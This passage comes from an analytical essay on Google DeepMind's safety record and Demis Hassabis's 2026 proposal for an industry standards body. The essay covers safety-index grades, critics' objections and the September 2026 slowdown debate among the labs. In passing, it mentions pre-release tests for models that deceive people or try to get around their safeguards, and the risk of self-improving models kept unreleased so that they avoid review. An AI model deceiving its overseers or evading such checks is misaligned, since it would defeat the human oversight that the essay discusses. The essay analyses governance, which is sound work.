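The most systematic comparison with rivals is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which also ran the Asilomar conference. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a company survey that Google DeepMind answered. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, with no fixed weights within an area, and the overall grade is the average of the six area grades.

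| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall (out of 4.3)** | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

Google DeepMind came third in the Index, ahead of Meta (D+), Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (both D-), and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all failed. It did not beat OpenAI or Anthropic in any area. This counts against the argument that Hassabis had to compete because his lab would be more careful than its rivals, although the differences are small and the Index relies heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

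However, the lab's score has risen from a year earlier, when it received a C- and 1.76 points in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The indicators changed somewhat between editions, so the gain may not mean much, but the scores do not show the lab's safety practices steadily deteriorating under competition.

The reviewers' comments are more critical than the grade. One wrote that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the promises to pause in earlier versions of its framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also weakened theirs, and reviewers saw a pattern in which companies are excused from applying strict rules if their competitors don't apply them. This is the best evidence that competition has weakened safety commitments across the industry. Reviewers also thought Google's political behavior didn't match what Hassabis conveyed in public, and called the company "largely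 uncooperative on policy".

### Promises about ethics and weapons

Google has a poor record of keeping its promises on other matters under pressure. When it bought DeepMind in 2014 it promised an ethics board, yet twelve years later the Index still found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives. In 2025 Google dropped the exclusion of weapons from its AI principles. In 2026 it signed a contract with the Pentagon, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over it. Hassabis has responded to the criticism by saying that the principles are unchanged. That may be true of their general aims, but their text no longer contains the exclusion. The military reversals concern principle 18, on an arms race in autonomous weapons, rather than principle 5. They are a reason to doubt that a voluntary safety promise will survive once it becomes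 expensive, though they are not evidence that Google tested Gemini badly.

### Why corner-cutting is hard to prove

A company can halve the time a safety review takes by automating tests or hiring more testers, and the review may be as good as before or better. It can also halve the time by dropping the slowest tests. To judge whether a shorter review is weaker, an outsider would need to know which tests the company had planned, which it ran, what they found and whether anyone who objected had the power to stop the release.

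The date a lab publishes a report doesn't show how well it tested the model, since a report can come out on the day of release after poor tests or three weeks late after excellent ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro became the clearest case against Google DeepMind because the company had promised a public document, and anyone could see that it was missing.

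## Has he worked for cooperation between rival labs?

Hassabis has argued for years that AI companies should cooperate, and in July 2026 he published a detailed proposal for how they could do so. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun planning their own standards body along similar lines. But none of this yet obliges them to test a model for longer or release it later.

### A statement and a forum

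On 30 May 2023, less than six weeks after Google announced the merger, Hassabis signed the Statement on AI Risk, organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman and Amodei signed it too, so the heads of three competing labs had publicly accepted that their own technology might be catastrophic. But the statement required no action from them and did not mention cooperation. Hassabis had not signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter two months earlier, which called on all labs to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months.

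Google took a more practical step that July, when it founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The members said they would support safety research, agree on best practices, and share information with one another and with governments. Kent Walker spoke for Google at the launch, so it is hard to tell how much credit Hassabis deserves.

The Forum has set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, a small sum for companies of this size. It has also published technical reports on testing models and writing safety frameworks. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This counts as cooperation under principle 5, because a lab that finds a flaw in its own model can warn a rival whose model may have the same one. But sharing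 information does not set a minimum standard of testing, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the members share.

### What he said about slowing down

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis warned that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe. According to the Axios article *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he thought rules would work only if most countries agreed to them, and he took the world's failure to cooperate on climate change as a bad sign. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's communiqué. He had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate.

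He went further at Davos in January 2026. The Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought he would. He had long hoped that leading scientists would take the last steps towards AGI together, in an international laboratory like CERN. But he doubted that one company, or even the whole West, would achieve much by stopping alone.

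A promise to slow down only if every company and country agrees commits a lab to very little, since nobody expects them all to agree. It is still useful for rivals to hear, because if each lab says it would slow down provided the others did, the remaining obstacles are trust and verification, which are easier to work on than a lab's determination to race whatever happens.

Amodei took a similar position in a discussion with Hassabis at the same meeting (World Economic Forum, 2026). Hassabis said that a slower pace than he was predicting would be better for society, but would need coordination. Amodei thought an enforceable agreement with China was very unlikely and preferred to deny it advanced chips. That would leave him competing with Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work something out.

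Hassabis asked for a slowdown in January 2026, when Google was doing well. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* reports that he mentioned his lab's return to the top of AI benchmarks in the same conversation. The timing is some evidence that he meant it, because a company that is losing a race has an obvious reason to want it slowed.

In his June talk at Stanford Graduate School of Business, where he worried about a "race to the bottom", he also called for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep up with the technology. Until then he had only made statements, but a month later he made a proposal.

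### The July 2026 framework

Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, three weeks before he stepped down as chief executive. He described the companies as being in an intense commercial and geopolitical race, with progress "outpacing our understanding of the technology". He proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

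The plan has six main steps:

1. The United States sets up the body and oversees it, with most of the money coming from industry. The board includes technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.
2. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and regularly updates them. A model that scores above the thresholds counts as a frontier model, wherever it comes from and whether it is open or closed. Weaker models from start-ups and universities are exempt.
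3. Frontier labs voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release.
4. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Labs help to write the tests at first. Later the body writes its own and keeps them secret, so that labs cannot train their models to pass.
5. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
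6. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier labs.

In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis added that independent members would have a majority on the watchdog's board and that he wanted it running "before year-end". He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs before he went public.

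Hassabis's framework fills the largest gap in principle 5, which never defines "safety standards". It would provide a specific test, an outside judge and, eventually, a penalty big enough to matter in the two-lab example, the loss of the American market. It also revives his 2017 proposal at Asilomar that the leading developers check their systems together. A coordinated slowdown goes well beyond anything in the principle.

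The voluntary stage is much weaker. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a lab could hand over its model the day before release and still count as taking part. A lab that refused could gain up to a month on its rivals. Hassabis hoped prestige would persuade labs to join, since being tested would show that a company mattered. He also wanted them to adopt good practices such as publishing model cards, which his own lab had failed to do on time for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

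The labs also had a commercial reason to like the idea. In June the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI then restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 to avoid the same treatment. Even a company that cares only about its release dates has reason to prefer a review of known length to this kind of disruption.

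### Objections to the framework

Most of the critics thought Hassabis had asked for too little. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was glad that Hassabis acknowledged the race but disappointed that he had no plan for what to do if tests showed a model to be dangerous. Soares also thought he had glossed over how far experts disagree, since some put the chance of total catastrophe at about 5% and others at 50% or more. The complaint about the missing plan is a little unfair, because in the later stages of Hassabis's proposal a model that fails cannot go on sale and the labs may have to slow down together. But Hassabis did not explain what result would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last or what a lab should do with a dangerous model it had already built.

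Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, asked whether the plan covered a model that a company never released and used only to build more powerful AI. As written, the review begins before a release, so a company could avoid it by not releasing the model. This is probably the plan's most serious gap, because Hassabis himself listed control of "recursively self-improving systems" among the coming dangers, and AI could begin improving itself inside a company long before release. A slowdown in development would cover such models, but the body would first have to know about them. A simple fix would be to start the review when a model crosses the benchmark thresholds, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

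Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst and forecaster, thought the body was better than nothing but worried that the industry would capture it. An industry that pays for its regulator and supplies much of its expertise has many ways to influence it. The independent majority and federal supervision that Hassabis proposed are sensible protections. They matter more here than in finance because only a handful of companies would supply most of the money.

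Connor Leahy, who campaigns against the development of superintelligence, would accept no version of the plan. He wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence and objected to giving the industry any regulatory power. Aaron Scher of MIRI also wanted a halt, under a long-term international treaty, and doubted the proposed body could verify or enforce a slowdown. His doubt is reasonable, because the threat of losing the American market would be powerful against a US company but not against a Chinese lab that sells mainly at home. Hassabis hoped an American scheme would grow into shared international standards, but that would take time, and he believed AGI was "probably only a few short years away".

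The choice between his plan and theirs depends mostly on how large the danger is and how soon it will come. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% would see little value in a 30-day review, but someone who is unsure, as Hassabis says he is, might want to build the capacity to test and slow down first, and decide later how much to use it.

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, made the opposite objection. He considered AI similar to other software and thought existing laws and incentives were sufficient. In June, the government used an existing export law to stop Anthropic's models without warning. This is evidence against his view, because existing law did not keep the state out of AI, and companies had no way of knowing what it required.

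Hassabis's rivals were more encouraging. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it excellent that Hassabis was laying out a framework for outside testing. Hassabis told Axios that the other major lab leaders agreed "at a high level", though this was his own account of private conversations. Amodei had already proposed a stricter approach, in which a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation could block unsafe models.

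### The September slowdown debate

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. Hassabis also backed him, writing that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

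The heads of four competing companies had now publicly favoured going slower, but they had not agreed on how much slower, for how long or who would check. A few days later, Hassabis joined other AI leaders at a meeting with King Charles in Scotland, which ended without commitments, Stan (2026) reported in *We will not lose control of our destiny*.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

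The allegation may fail, since agreeing with a rival in public is different from making a deal with him. But it raises a problem that principle 5 doesn't address. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from jointly restricting what they sell, which a coordinated slowdown could do. A slowdown is safest legally if a government orders or supervises it, as Hassabis had proposed in July.

### Does the standards body exist?

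OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Chinese financial site JRJ's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly move to form an AI safety standards body* (2026) traces the idea's public origin to Hassabis's July proposal.

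The companies had wanted the government involved. Li (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up an AI safety organisation* that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first.

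| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Yes, by the United States | None |
| Testing before release | By the body, with federal agencies | Support for outside testers; its own role undecided |
| Models covered | All frontier models | Undecided; Meta not expected in the first round |
| Penalty | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not specified |
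| Coordinated slowdown | Possible | Not mentioned in reports |
| Start | Before the end of 2026 | End of 2026 or early 2027 |

The companies' plan has some substance. The body would write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify outside auditors, and turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. That last task would have been useful in 2025, when Google and its critics disagreed over whether the company's commitments covered an "experimental" release.

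But without the government, the plan loses the protections that best addressed Wildeford's worry about capture. It also has no obvious way to punish a lab that ignores it, whereas FINRA can discipline brokers because American law requires most of them to join. The planned appointments raise questions about independence too. Li lists Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, among the possible scientific advisers, although the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Li also reports that some in the industry worry the body could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers.

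*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) still described the authority as a plan on 28 September, and there is no sign that it has launched since. Hassabis could still get a standards body by the end of 2026, but probably not the government-backed one he asked for.

### What Google has done since

Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, and Amodei made a similar promise for Anthropic. Google does not appear to have done the same. It held back Gemini 4 Argon for two weeks, but that decision covered only one model and involved no agreement with a rival. There is no public evidence that the September talks have led Google to share models or test results with its competitors.

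Google also passed up a modest opportunity to cooperate when it did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, so signing would have required little of Google. Google may have had a good reason to stay out, and Hassabis was no longer running the lab. Still, the promise was very close to what he had been recommending, and two of Google's main rivals accepted it.

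Hassabis has continued to press governments to act. On 28 November he and Amodei each spoke to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who asked how worried they were about the pace of progress. Two days later Burnham called for an international agreement, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), under which humans would keep control of AI, developers would report risks openly and independent experts could check their work. Hassabis shared the statement within hours. According to Ifeng's *Burnham warns that AI may be nearing a tipping point of self-improvement* (2026), he wrote that human oversight and adaptable safety standards were essential as AI accelerated, and that he looked forward to working with governments. Burnham has asked the companies to help the UK AI Security Institute write new international standards, and the institute is due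 to publish details before the next G20 meeting in Miami.
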